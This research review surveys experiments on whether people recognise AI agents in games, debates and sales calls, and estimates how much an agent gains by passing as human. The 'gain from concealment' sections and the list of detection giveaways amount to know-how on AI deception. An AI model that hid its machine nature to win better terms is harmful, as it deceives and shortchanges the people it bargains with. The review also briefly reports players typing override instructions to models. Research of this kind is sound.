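Fourteen students, or 27% of the human players in these games, identified an agent in the chat. They did so in nine games, and nobody raised the idea in the other eight. More students may have been suspicious, because the researchers' keyword filter could miss an accusation and a student could have kept quiet.

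Many of the agents' giveaways were software faults. One agent replied to itself and then argued against its own reply. Others greeted a student again mid-conversation, forgot what they had discussed earlier, or stopped abruptly when they reached their message limit. Students also noticed long, formal messages and repeated phrases.

The students found the agents less convincing than people, whether or not they recognised them as AI. Students changed their minds after 3% of completed conversations with agents and 16% of those with humans in the same games. In the exit survey, 31 of the 42 votes for the least convincing player went to agents. Yet the agents earned more points overall than the humans, partly because the agents changed their minds readily and ended up in the majority.

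The survey had no question about whether any of the players had been an AI, and the students were told about the AI only after they had submitted it. Asking them beforehand would have shown how many of those who voiced no suspicion had also been suspicious.

### Similar perception, opposite verdicts

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes a persuasion experiment in which participants talked with advisors, some human and some run by a language model, who argued for particular answers. In the exit survey, 94% of those who had talked to the language model correctly judged it to be an AI, but 53% of those who had talked to a human also said "AI".

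The table compares these answers with the accusations in the diet debate, which are given as shares of conversations. Students identified an agent in 21 of 152 conversations with agents, and made one accusation in 140 conversations in all-human games. Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c, negative for a tendency to say "AI") are calculated from these rates, with the usual half-count correction for the debate.

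| Experiment | Evidence of detection | AIs called AI | Humans called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet debate | Accusation during the chat | 14% | 0.7% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Advisors | Answer in an exit survey | 94% | 53% | 1.5 | −0.8 |

The hit rates are far apart but the sensitivities are fairly close, so most of the difference is in how readily people said "AI". Students in the debate seldom accused anyone of being an AI, and were nearly always right when they did. Survey respondents said "AI" so often that, if half of the advisors had been AIs, only 64% of those verdicts would have been correct. The comparison is rough, since the agents and tasks differed and the debate figure depends on a single false alarm. Still, neither hit rate, 14% or 94%, is a good measure of how well people can recognise an AI.

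Length was probably an important clue with the advisors, because the language model's messages were about four times as long as the humans'. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in a paid quiz. Persuaders tried to steer quiz takers towards a right or wrong answer, and the human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote 14. Claude's sentences were also twice as long.

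The instructions warned quiz takers that their partner could be "another human participant or an AI". The main analysis covers how often they followed the partner's advice, not what they thought the partner was. Claude was more persuasive than the human partners at first, but its advantage shrank by about one percentage point with each question. This shows that quiz takers responded differently to the two kinds of partner, but not whether they could tell which kind they had.

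Quiz takers also became warier of Claude after confidently rejecting a wrong answer it had argued for. They followed 60.5% of its later suggestions, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. Quiz takers may have recognised that Claude was a machine and trusted it less after an error, or they may have tired of its repetitive style, which a language model used as a rater also detected. A single question at the end of the quiz could have helped separate these explanations.

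### What missing answers leave unknown

Very few experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to have had unwarned people bargain, trade or play trust, ultimatum or public-goods games by chat with a language model, and then asked them whether they thought it was one. The closest large experiment used warned players. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 Chinese students played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each time. Before each choice, the two players exchanged two messages each, in their own words. The agents ran on GPT-4.

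In half of the experiment, students were told what their partners were. In the other half, they were told only that partners were "intelligent machines or humans", and they said afterwards which they believed they had faced. If the groups were equal in size, about 432 students in this second half faced agents and 144 faced people, enough to estimate both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate fairly precisely. But the main article gives detailed results only for the students who were told, so it reports neither rate.

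Not asking players whether they suspected an agent also makes other results harder to interpret. Suppose that players offer 50 cents of a dollar to opponents they think are human and 40 cents to those they think are machines. If 30% of them recognize a hidden agent as a machine, the average offer to it will be 47 cents. A researcher who didn't ask may report 47 cents as what people offer an agent that passes as human, although the players who thought it was human offered 50.

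Players who don't voice suspicion may still be able to tell an AI from a human, as an experiment outside games shows. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, 22 people exchanged texts with a human and with a language model without knowing that either was a machine. Some had brief doubts, usually because the model seemed to know about so many things, but it kept up its human persona throughout. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was a language model, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. The participants had evidently noticed a difference, but most had not taken it as a sign of a machine.

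Testing properly whether players can tell they are facing an AI takes little extra work. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) paired participants with GPT-5 or another person for 50 rounds and called both the "partner". People assigned to GPT-5 waited a random time before being matched, so that an instant match would not reveal the AI. At the end, all participants said whether they thought their partner was a human or an AI, how confident they were and why. The study used a coordination game, in which both sides want the same outcome, but the design would work equally well for bargaining.

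### Why short and narrow exchanges help an agent

A short conversation gives a player few clues to add up. If each message is equally revealing and independent of the others, sensitivity grows with the square root of their number:

d′ for n messages = √n × d′ for one message

Human pairs in the Facebook game averaged only 6.6 turns of 7.6 words, so each player saw about three messages and 25 words from the other. If a single message had a d′ of 0.2, it would be almost useless by itself. Three messages would give a d′ of 0.35, enough to pick the AI from a pair of one human and one AI about 60% of the time. A hundred messages would give a d′ of 2.0, and the player would be right about 92% of the time.

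Sensitivity will usually grow more slowly than this because real messages are not independent. An agent that always writes formally, for example, repeats one clue instead of adding new ones. Extra time also helps little against an agent that makes few mistakes, as Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games with GPT-5 suggest. But some mistakes take time to appear. Students could notice that the debate agents had forgotten an earlier conversation only because the students returned for a second one. In the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner every round, no agent had to remember an earlier conversation with the same person.

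A narrow topic helps an agent pass as human because it makes people sound alike. There are few ways to ask for two hats and a ball, and 76% of the messages that Facebook's imitation agent produced when negotiating with itself had already appeared in its training data. A player who received one of these was reading a sentence that a person had written. When the agent picks from a fixed list of messages, as in the games with S#, it cannot make language errors, and players can identify it only by which message it chooses and what it does next.

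Like the formal language that Diplomat used, narrow topics and fixed messages stop human players from showing that they are human, which brings the hit rate and the false-alarm rate closer together. Unwarned players may then accuse almost nobody, while warned players may accuse agents and humans about equally often.

Time pressure and low pay leave players with little attention for judging whether their partner is an AI. Facebook's workers earned 15 cents per dialogue and five cents more for a perfect score, which gave them a good reason to finish quickly but not to test their partner. A limit that applies only to the agent can help players identify it. The debate agents had a message limit that did not apply to the students, and one student recognised an agent because it ended the conversation when it reached the limit.

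## How people play once they know the opponent is a machine

Spotting an AI agent changes a game only if players treat machines differently from people. The Diplomacy players who knew a computer was taking part lied to Cicero more often than to each other. But Cicero also played and wrote differently from the humans, so they may have been reacting to its behavior rather than to the fact that it was a machine. Researchers have to control what players believe about an opponent separately from how the opponent behaves to isolate the effect of knowing it is a machine.

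### Separating the label from the opponent

When a player switches from a human opponent to a known machine, both the opponent's label and its behavior change. The machine may keep its promises more reliably or punish betrayal for longer. Comparing people who know they face a human with people who know they face a machine therefore measures the combined effect of both.

A two-by-two design separates them. Some players face a human and others a machine, and within each group the researchers tell some players the truth and the rest the opposite. Let C(machine, human) be the average rate of cooperation among players whose opponent is a machine that they believe to be human, with the actual opponent first and the stated one second. The two effects on an encounter with a known machine are then:

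- Label effect: C(machine, machine) − C(machine, human)
- Opponent effect: C(machine, human) − C(human, human)

Their sum, C(machine, machine) − C(human, human), is the difference researchers measure when they tell all players the truth. It can be zero even when the label has a large effect, because a machine that is good at winning cooperation may offset a label that discourages it.

### Fifty rounds with a person or a bot

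*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) used this design with 698 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. Afterwards, the researchers asked players to recall what the instructions had said about the partner, and excluded the ten who got it wrong, along with their partners.

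The machine partner was S++, a learning algorithm closely related to S# but without its messages. S++ rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. Like S#, it tries another strategy when its earnings fall below an "aspiration level", which starts at the payoff for mutual cooperation and changes with experience.

Players cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and 41% of rounds with people, counting both true and false labels. Telling players that their partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues plot the results for the four groups round by round but do not give each group's average, so the averages in the table are estimates. They fit the published totals if the "bot" label lowered cooperation by ten points with both kinds of partner.

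| Actual partner | Stated partner | Players | Estimated cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 170 | 46% |
| Human | Bot | 180 | 36% |
| Bot | Human | 160 | 51% |
| Bot | Bot | 188 | 41% |

On these estimates, players who thought S++ was human cooperated with it five points more than with a person. Telling them it was a bot lowered their cooperation by ten points, to five points below the rate for a person. This agrees with the researchers' conclusion that disclosure eliminated the bot's advantage. The gap between known bots and known humans narrowed towards the end of the game, but only because people cooperated less with each other while the bot's partners kept cooperating at the same modest rate.

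The researchers describe the penalty as a prejudice that players held from the start and never gave up. The opening moves support this only partly. In the first round, when players had only the label to go on, the label made no statistically significant difference, though the data also fit a moderate effect. In the second round, the odds of cooperating were about 1.6 times as high with a partner labeled human as with one labeled a bot. They were 2.7 times as high if the partner had cooperated in the first round, so players were already giving more weight to the partner's behavior than to its label.

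Part of the ten-point penalty may also have come from S++ itself. As its aspiration level falls, it becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation, and the level fell further when players knew they were facing a bot. Someone who defected against a known bot could therefore make it less cooperative, which gave them a new reason to defect. The algorithm thus behaved differently under the two labels, although Talal Rahwan, a senior member of the team, told Scientific American (*People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*) that people kept to their prejudice "no matter what the algorithm did".

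Researchers can prevent this feedback by fixing the partner's strategy in advance. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes an experiment in which programmed partners, labelled as either bots or humans, each followed one of several strategies. With the label held constant, the odds that a player cooperated were 2.5 times as high against tit-for-tat, which copies the player's previous move, as against a partner that chose at random. Against a partner that always defected, the odds were little more than half those against the random partner.

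### Advice that did not help

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tested whether honest advice could remove the penalty. They told another 190 players that their partner was a bot and that, according to data, people are "better off if they treat the bot as if it were a human". These players cooperated no more than those who received no advice.

The advice was only one sentence, so its failure does not show that the prejudice cannot be corrected. It did not explain how the bot would respond or how much a player could gain. It also did not recommend cooperating, and people in this experiment cooperated less than half the time even with partners they knew to be human. Players who cooperated more earned more against the bots (a correlation of 0.58), but part of that correlation may reflect games in which both sides happened to cooperate more.

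### Games in which the label made little difference

The penalty seems to depend on whether players can single out the machine. In the group experiment in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), players decided how many tokens to contribute alongside a bot labelled either human or AI. They received anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, so they could not see what the bot had done. Any effect of the label on contributions was smaller than five tokens, or 5% of what each player could give. Players mostly followed the rest of the group, whose contributions slowly declined under both labels.

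Under these rules, a player could give an AI less only by giving everyone less. But the same players did not act systematically differently depending on the opponent's label in a prisoner's dilemma played once afterwards, so the anonymous feedback may not be the whole explanation.

*Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* reports a test with 128 people in which players could identify the bots. The researchers marked each bot's position in the network for some groups but not for others. With bots that reciprocated, average wealth was 248 in the marked groups and 228 in the unmarked ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Because this average covers the whole network, players could have shifted some of their generosity from bots to people without changing it much.

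Even in two-player games, the effect of being told the opponent is a machine may vary from person to person. In the prisoner's dilemma of *When Trust Collides* (2025), the opponent's declared identity affected how often participants cooperated and how long they took to decide. The effect on cooperation was only just significant (p = 0.04). It also differed between men and women, so an average drop in cooperation with machines may hide differences between groups.

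### Fair machines and obliging ones

How the machine behaves can matter as much as its label. Wang and colleagues gave the agents in their prisoner's dilemma one of three personas. Selfish agents pursued their own score, cooperative agents tried to help the human, and fair agents balanced the two interests but slightly favored their own. Students who knew they were facing machines cooperated with the fair agents about as often as other students cooperated with each other. They cooperated significantly less with both the selfish and the cooperative agents.

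The cooperative agents almost always cooperated and kept their promises. Many students agreed in the chat to cooperate with them and then defected. When asked to estimate how often others had cooperated with these agents, students split into two groups. One group expected people to cooperate in return, and the other expected them to take advantage of the agents.

Fair agents sometimes broke their word, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this made them seem more like people, who cooperate but not unconditionally. Of all the agents, people cooperated most with those that occasionally broke promises. But the personas also differed in what they wrote and how they chose, so the broken promises may not have caused the higher cooperation.

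Students reached agreements with the fair agents more often than with each other, but they also broke those agreements more often. These differences roughly cancelled out, so the overall rate of cooperation was about the same.

The main results were the same in the half of the experiment where students did not know which kind of partner they had. This suggests that the agents' behavior, not just an explicit label, produced the differences between personas. Believing that a partner is a machine may still have had an effect, because some of these students will have guessed correctly, and Wang and colleagues never told anyone that an agent was human.

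### Talking with GPT-5.2

A newer experiment, *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), gave players a machine partner that could remember earlier defections. The 234 participants, at two British universities, played seven prisoner's dilemma games. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted five rounds on average. Each player earned 30 points when both cooperated and 17 when both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing.

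Three groups knowingly played against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. One could not chat, one chatted before the first round of each game, and one chatted before every round. A fourth group played other participants and chatted before every round. The model started each game with no memory of earlier ones, just as people in the fourth group started each game with a new partner.

| Partner and chat | Participants | Participants' own cooperation | Both cooperated, games 1–3 | Both cooperated, games 5–7 |
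|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 49% | 34% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before each game | 72 | 84% | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before each round | 54 | 85% | 83% | 82% |
| Human, chat before each round | 54 | 76% | 65% | 70% |

One conversation before the game raised participants' cooperation with GPT-5.2 by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added less than one point. Without chat, the model opened by cooperating in nearly every game, but participants did so only 58% of the time. When cooperation broke down in these games, the human defected first 99.6% of the time. Participants without chat slowly cooperated more as they gained experience, while those with chat cooperated from the beginning.

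Anwar and Georgalos think later conversations added little because GPT-5.2 caused few problems that needed repair. It followed the rule it had announced and rarely defected first. Its play mostly resembled tit-for-tat, so a participant who defected could expect it to retaliate in the next round. The students who exploited Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents didn't face retaliation because they never met the same partner again. People may be less likely to exploit a cooperative machine if it can also retaliate.

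Participants who chatted before every round cooperated 8.4 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with a person. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.051) and shrank to three points in the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people cooperate with a known AI at least as much as with a human once the two sides can talk.

Every participant knew whether the opponent was a person or a machine, so this comparison combines the label effect with the opponent effect. People may still have been reluctant to cooperate with a machine, but GPT-5.2's reliability may have made up for it. Two other differences complicate the comparison. Participants had 120 seconds per round to chat with the model, to allow for its slow replies, but 40 seconds with a person. The two groups also played at different universities, although the researchers do not expect this to have mattered.

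Anwar and Georgalos also write that the penalty for machines disappears with communication. Their experiment cannot show this, because no human pairs played without chat, so they could not measure the penalty without communication. They cite an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler with the same payoffs, in which human pairs without chat cooperated only 26% of the time. That is well below the 49% with GPT-5.2, but the two figures are not comparable, because the earlier players saw their partner's moves through a signal that was wrong one time in ten, which makes cooperation harder to sustain.

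The partner's identity may have affected people's strategies more than how much they cooperated. From the sequences of moves, the researchers estimate that 40% of participants with a human partner played tit-for-tat, compared with none of those with GPT-5.2. They estimate that 40% cooperated unconditionally with the model, compared with 15% with a person. But these strategies look identical until somebody defects, and fewer than one in six rounds with GPT-5.2 came after a defection. Some participants who seemed to cooperate unconditionally may never have had a reason to retaliate.

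### Guessing what a language model will guess

People may also change their play because they expect a machine to think differently. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) studied this in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* using a "beauty contest", a number-guessing game that economists use to measure how far people reason about each other. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100. The player closest to two thirds of the average wins £3, and ties split the prize.

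The best guess depends on what the other players guess. A player who expects an average of 50 should guess about 33. If everyone reasons that way, the target falls to 22, and if everyone anticipates that, it falls to about 15. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to zero, the game's Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own guess. Most people stop after a few steps, so zero is a good choice only against opponents who also guess low.

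In April 2024, 72 students played this game against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess fell from 29 to 23. Half of them guessed lower against the language models, by 18 points on average, while 38% guessed higher, by about seven points. Most of the drop came from students who switched to zero, a guess that three students made against people and 11 made against the models.

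When asked to explain their choice, six of these 11 said the models would be able to reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would choose the same number and share the prize. This is surprising because the players compete for a fixed sum.

Barak and Costa-Gomes report that students with strong strategic reasoning were especially likely to choose zero against the models. The researchers identified these students with several tests, including whether a student found the best choice in a two-player version of the game, where zero never does worse than any other guess. The finding is tentative because the difference from the other students was not quite significant (p = 0.066) and the paper gives inconsistent counts of the group.

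The order of the tasks is a bigger problem, because every student played against people first. They may have guessed lower against the models because they had thought about the game for longer. In three of the four sessions, the students had already played several versions of the game before the relevant one against people. In those sessions, the average guess fell by only 4.1 points, which could be due to chance. The share choosing zero still rose from 5.6% to 16.7%, but with 54 students this was not quite significant either.

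The students' expectations were wrong for the models used here, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which both chose 50. The mistake did not hurt the students' results, because any number below 50, including zero, wins against two guesses of 50. The students received no feedback until the end, so they could not revise their view of the models.

Players saw nothing of their opponents before choosing, so the opponents' actual behaviour could not influence them. This gives the design an advantage over the repeated dilemmas, because the researchers could study the effect of the label without giving anyone false information.

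### Accepting less and giving less

People are not always hostile to an opponent they know is a machine. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. Many people still reject low offers.

Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, had 19 people respond to proposed splits of $10. They rejected offers of $1 or $2 more often when they believed a person had made them than when they believed a computer had. One possible reason is that a low offer from a computer is less insulting. Another is that rejecting it punishes nobody, because a computer has no use for the money.

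People accept lower offers from a machine, but they also offer it less. In the three-player bargaining experiment in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, players labelled human who faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI opened by offering the "human" 3.3 of 12 points and the "AI" 2.4. In groups with mixed labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less. All the players were people, so the way AIs actually play cannot explain the difference.

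The researchers told some groups that the AI was an independent agent and others that it acted for a human. The gap between how much people gave human and AI opponents was almost the same in both cases, at £0.16 a round for independent agents and £0.15 for representatives. This gives little support to the idea that people are harsh to machines only because they see no human victim, which should have made them more generous to an AI that represented someone. However, the results do not quite rule out a small benefit from having a human behind the AI, and some players may have paid little attention to the description.

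People's lower cooperation with machines does not seem to come from low expectations either. According to Anwar and Georgalos's summary of Karpus and colleagues (2021), people in one-shot games expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, but they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the students rated both the fair and the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than human partners, yet broke more promises to the agents.

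Players often credit a machine with good reasoning and good intentions and tolerate low offers from it, yet still feel freer to betray it. A general distrust of machines would not produce this combination. In a one-shot dilemma, a player who expects the opponent to cooperate can expect to gain more by defecting, and guilt is one of the few things that hold the player back. If a machine arouses less guilt, high expectations of it can make exploitation more tempting. In a repeated game against an opponent that retaliates, the same expectations favour cooperation, which would fit the high cooperation rates with GPT-5.2 once participants had talked to it.

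The evidence for reduced guilt is weaker than the evidence for reduced cooperation. It relies on what players said about their feelings, and people may find it easier to admit that they don't regret cheating a computer. A wider decline in goodwill has more support. Anwar and Georgalos cite Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), among others, as finding that people cooperate less when they know they face an AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* also cites research in which fairness and trust fell when a language model made a partner's decisions. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* reports that Sandoval and colleagues found less cooperation with robots than with people in the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game, but no change in reciprocity.

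### The need to misinform players

The full two-by-two design requires researchers to lie to some players. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues gave false information to 340 of their 698 players. Of those 340, 180 were playing with a person they believed to be a bot. The researchers could not have asked for specific consent, because a player who knows that the label may be false no longer believes it. At most, people can agree in advance to research that may mislead them, and learn the truth afterwards.

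Deception also has a practical drawback. Experiments on labels work only if players believe the labels, and players who discover that one was false have reason to doubt the next. Yet the most pressing questions are about concealed machines. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, commenting on the 2019 experiment for Nature Middle East (2019), hoped for a right to know in most situations. He also called for much more research on both disclosed and undisclosed bots. Studying undisclosed bots requires not telling at least some participants that they are playing one.

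Researchers can avoid outright lies by withholding the partner's identity, as Wang and colleagues did. But players then form their own beliefs, and those who suspect a machine may differ in other ways from those who do not, so comparing the two groups would not show what the suspicion caused. Researchers can test the label without deception if players make a single choice before any contact with the opponent, as in the beauty contest. However, this design cannot show how the label affects a player's response to threats, apologies or broken promises over 50 rounds.

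## What an agent gains in bargaining by going undetected

People often give less to an opponent they know is a machine than to a person, so an agent may earn more when its opponents think it is human. It may also earn more because it bargains well. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would remove only the first advantage, so it helps to measure the two separately.

### Skill and the gain from concealment

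The calculation needs three average payoffs from the same game:

- H: what the agent earns when its opponents believe it is human
- K: what the same agent earns when they know it is an AI
- P: what a human earns in the same seat

The agent's skill is H − P, its advantage over a human when opponents treat both as human. The gain from concealment, C, is H − K. If a share d of opponents detect the agent, it earns K from them and H from the rest, so its expected payoff is

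K + (1 − d)C

In an invented example, two players divide $10. A human in one of the seats gets $5.00 on average. An agent in that seat gets $5.50 when its opponents think it is human and $4.80 when they know it is an agent. Its skill is worth $0.50 and concealment is worth $0.70. If a fifth of its opponents recognise it, the agent can expect $4.80 + 0.8 × $0.70 = $5.36.

This agent earns 50 cents more than a human when undetected, but detection lowers its earnings by 70 cents. It therefore earns more than a human on average as long as fewer than about 71% of opponents detect it (0.50 / 0.70). If all of them detect it, it earns 20 cents less than a human, even though it bargains better.

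C can also be negative, which means the agent would do better to reveal that it is a machine. Suppose an agent in an ultimatum game always offers $2 of the $10 and keeps $8. If people accept that offer half the time from a person but 70% of the time from a machine, because a low offer from a machine insults them less, the agent earns an average of $4.00 per game when hidden and $5.60 when known. C is then −$1.60.

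Most experiments include only some of the three payoffs, and what they measure depends on which conditions they compare.

| Comparison | What it measures | In the first example, with d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed agent minus human | Skill − dC | $0.36 |
| Undisclosed agent minus disclosed agent | (1 − d)C | $0.56 |
| Disclosed agent minus human | Skill − C | −$0.20 |

Only the comparison between an undisclosed and a disclosed agent isolates C. If some players recognize the undisclosed agent as an AI, the comparison underestimates the size of C. Dividing the result by 1 − d corrects this, but researchers can estimate d only if they asked players what they thought they were facing.

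The formula also assumes that players who work out that they are facing an AI behave like players who knew from the start. Someone who finds out halfway through may feel tricked and offer even less, while someone with a mild suspicion may not change their behavior. Cicero's results in Diplomacy can't be split in this way, because its games with and without a warning differed in too many other respects.

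### Sales calls with and without disclosure

The largest measured effect of concealment comes from telephone sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, and the chatbot either did not disclose what it was or did so at different points, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

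Customers bought as often from the undisclosed chatbot as from proficient workers, and four times as often as from inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed its identity before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%.

The chatbot's advantage in skill was therefore about zero over a proficient worker but large over a beginner. C does not depend on the choice of workers, because it compares the chatbot's own sales with and without disclosure. Here C was about four fifths of the chatbot's undisclosed sales. If a fifth of customers in the undisclosed calls had recognised the chatbot anyway and bought as rarely as those who were told, the true loss from being known would be slightly larger, about 83%.

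Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and had shorter calls. They also considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was the same program. Luo and colleagues attribute the fall in sales to this perception. Sales fell less among customers who had used AI before.

### How far a sales call resembles bargaining

A sales call is more like the end of an ultimatum game than a negotiation, because the customer hears an offer and accepts or refuses it. *Better than Human?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the offer in the 2019 experiment as an attractive loan renewal, so customers may have lost something by refusing. But they had not asked for the call and could easily hang up.

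A bargainer who refuses to deal with a machine gives up their own share of the gains, which should discourage outright refusal. They can penalise the machine and lose less themselves by asking for slightly better terms. An agent that conceals that it is a machine may therefore benefit mostly by getting better deals in bargaining, whereas in sales it has to benefit by making more deals.

Even in business calls, the effect of disclosure varies widely. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports an experiment in which a truck-sharing platform's chatbot called 11,000 drivers. Disclosing its identity at the start reduced the probability of a response by around 11%. Drivers may have been more willing to listen because the calls concerned possible work. However, responding is also a smaller commitment than making a purchase, so the 11% is not directly comparable with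 the 80%.

The researchers also gave the chatbot interjections and filler words. These raised the probability that a driver intended to accept an order by more than 10%, and results improved even when the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot. A humanlike manner can therefore help an agent even when it doesn't deceive anyone. An experimenter who compares a humanlike, undisclosed agent with a mechanical, disclosed one would wrongly count this benefit as part of C.

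### A bargaining game with false labels

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* comes closer to measuring C in a negotiation. The analysis covers 2,234 people, who played in groups of three for ten rounds. In each round they divided 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. The points lost value steadily over two minutes. Players saw whether each opponent was labelled human or AI but did not know their own label.

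The 18% loss reported earlier for players labelled AI is relative to players labelled human in mixed groups, who gained from the points the players labelled AI lost. Estimating C requires comparing players with different labels who face the same opponents. Against two opponents labelled human, a player labelled AI earned about £0.147 less per round than a player labelled human. The average in groups where everyone was labelled human was £0.805, so this loss is also about 18%.

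In groups with one "AI" and two "humans", however, the "AI" earned £0.223 less per round than each "human". About two thirds of this gap was what the "AI" lost, and the rest was what each "human" gained from having a weaker rival. Comparing an agent with the people in its own group would therefore overstate C by about half.

Every player was a person, so £0.147 is the value of C for a hypothetical agent that bargains exactly like a human and does not know whether its opponents have been told it is an AI. A real agent could have a different C. If it knew its opponents had been told, it might make more attractive offers or agree sooner. The players also could not chat, so an agent could not have persuaded them or annoyed them with repetition.

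The experiment with S++ tested a real agent under both labels, but it measured C in terms of cooperation, which fell by about ten percentage points under the "bot" label. With the common prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an opponent's cooperation adds three or four points to an agent's score for the round, so this fall would lower its average score by 0.3 to 0.4 points a round if its own moves stayed the same. No published experiment seems to have repeated this comparison with a language model that bargains by chat.

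### Where the gain comes from

An agent that passes as human keeps the goodwill that people extend to each other. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, losing that goodwill accounted for most of what players lost by being labelled AI. The paper attributes 71% of the earnings gap between players labelled human and those labelled AI to worse terms in the agreements that the AI-labelled players joined. Even when all three players accepted a division, those labelled AI earned about £0.12 less. The penalty did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds, although players had plenty of time to notice that those labelled AI behaved like people.

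In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), people divided 100 points with either another person or an agent based on a GPT model. The two sides took turns making up to three offers, and each rejection reduced the value of a later agreement to 60% of its previous value for one side and 40% for the other. People offered more to human opponents than to the agent. However, they played ten rounds and may have learned what the agent would accept, so the lower offers could be a response to its behaviour as well as its identity.

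An undetected agent may also gain because people feel more bound by promises to a person. Choi and colleagues studied calls from a Chinese lender to borrowers who had missed a payment. The AI callers had a synthetic voice that borrowers could easily recognise as a machine's. In a randomised comparison of first conversations, 21% fewer borrowers promised to repay when the caller was an AI than when it was a human. Borrowers who promised an AI were also less likely to keep their word than those who promised a human.

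By the fifth day after the due date, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers. Human callers then took over the AI's cases and nearly closed the gap, but 0.7 points of it remained a year later. Early contact with a caller known to be an AI may therefore have slightly reduced repayment in the long run.

These results mix the effects of skill and concealment. The AI callers used from 2021 to 2023 sorted borrowers' replies into five categories and ended the call if a reply fitted none of them, so they were probably less persuasive than people even apart from their synthetic voice. This could explain why they obtained fewer promises, and perhaps also why borrowers took those promises less seriously. To isolate the effect of concealment, the lender would have had to give the same program a voice that borrowers believed was human.

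Passing as human may also protect an agent from opponents who team up against it. In the labelled bargaining groups, players labelled AI were part of 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for those labelled human. When a player labelled human faced one opponent with each label and made a two-player deal, the partner was the other player labelled human 62.9% of the time. But exclusion accounted for only 29% of the difference in earnings, so players did not usually exclude those labelled AI. The risk could be greater in Diplomacy, where some players have tried to identify the agent in order to attack it.

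Finally, opponents who don't suspect a machine have no reason to look for a machine's weaknesses. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a self-published web report, describes games of So Long Sucker from January and February 2026, in which four players form alliances they must eventually betray to win. Each person knowingly faced three language models, and people won 88.4% of 605 completed games, compared with the 25% expected if all four players had been equally good.

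In 12 games, people tried to exploit the model by typing instructions, for example telling it to forget its earlier prompts and trust the human. None of the models obeyed, and the people won these games through ordinary play.

The high win rate is only a weak sign that people exploit known agents. When a model had captured some chips and could harm another player, it chose to harm another model 86% of the time. Random choices would have produced 67%, since two of its three opponents were models. People may have won mainly because the models weakened each other, and the models could have done this just as often if they had passed as human. People also finished only about a tenth of the games they opened, although they abandoned most of the rest before anyone had been eliminated. Without games against undisclosed models, the results don't measure C or how much an agent loses from any one weakness.

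### When an agent may prefer to be known

Some people may bargain less hard with a machine. Fu and colleagues cite Shen and Jin (2024), who asked people to imagine negotiating as consumers. Participants adjusted their counteroffers less against an algorithm than against a person, because they thought the algorithm's offers were more accurate and better informed. If a first price carries more weight when a machine sets it, a seller could gain by disclosing the machine. But the participants had no money at stake, and the effect was strongest among those from lower socioeconomic backgrounds.

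The sign of C may also depend on whether the agent makes or receives the offers. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, people were about as willing to accept unfair offers from an ordinary AI as from a person. So being known as an AI seemed to put the agent at a disadvantage when it received offers, but not clearly when it made them.

In the 2003 ultimatum game, people accepted low offers more often from a machine than from a person. But Fu and colleagues report that Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found more rejections of disadvantageous offers from an AI in a repeated version of the game. Players who expect further offers may reject a machine's low offer, even if it does not insult them, in the hope of teaching it to offer more.

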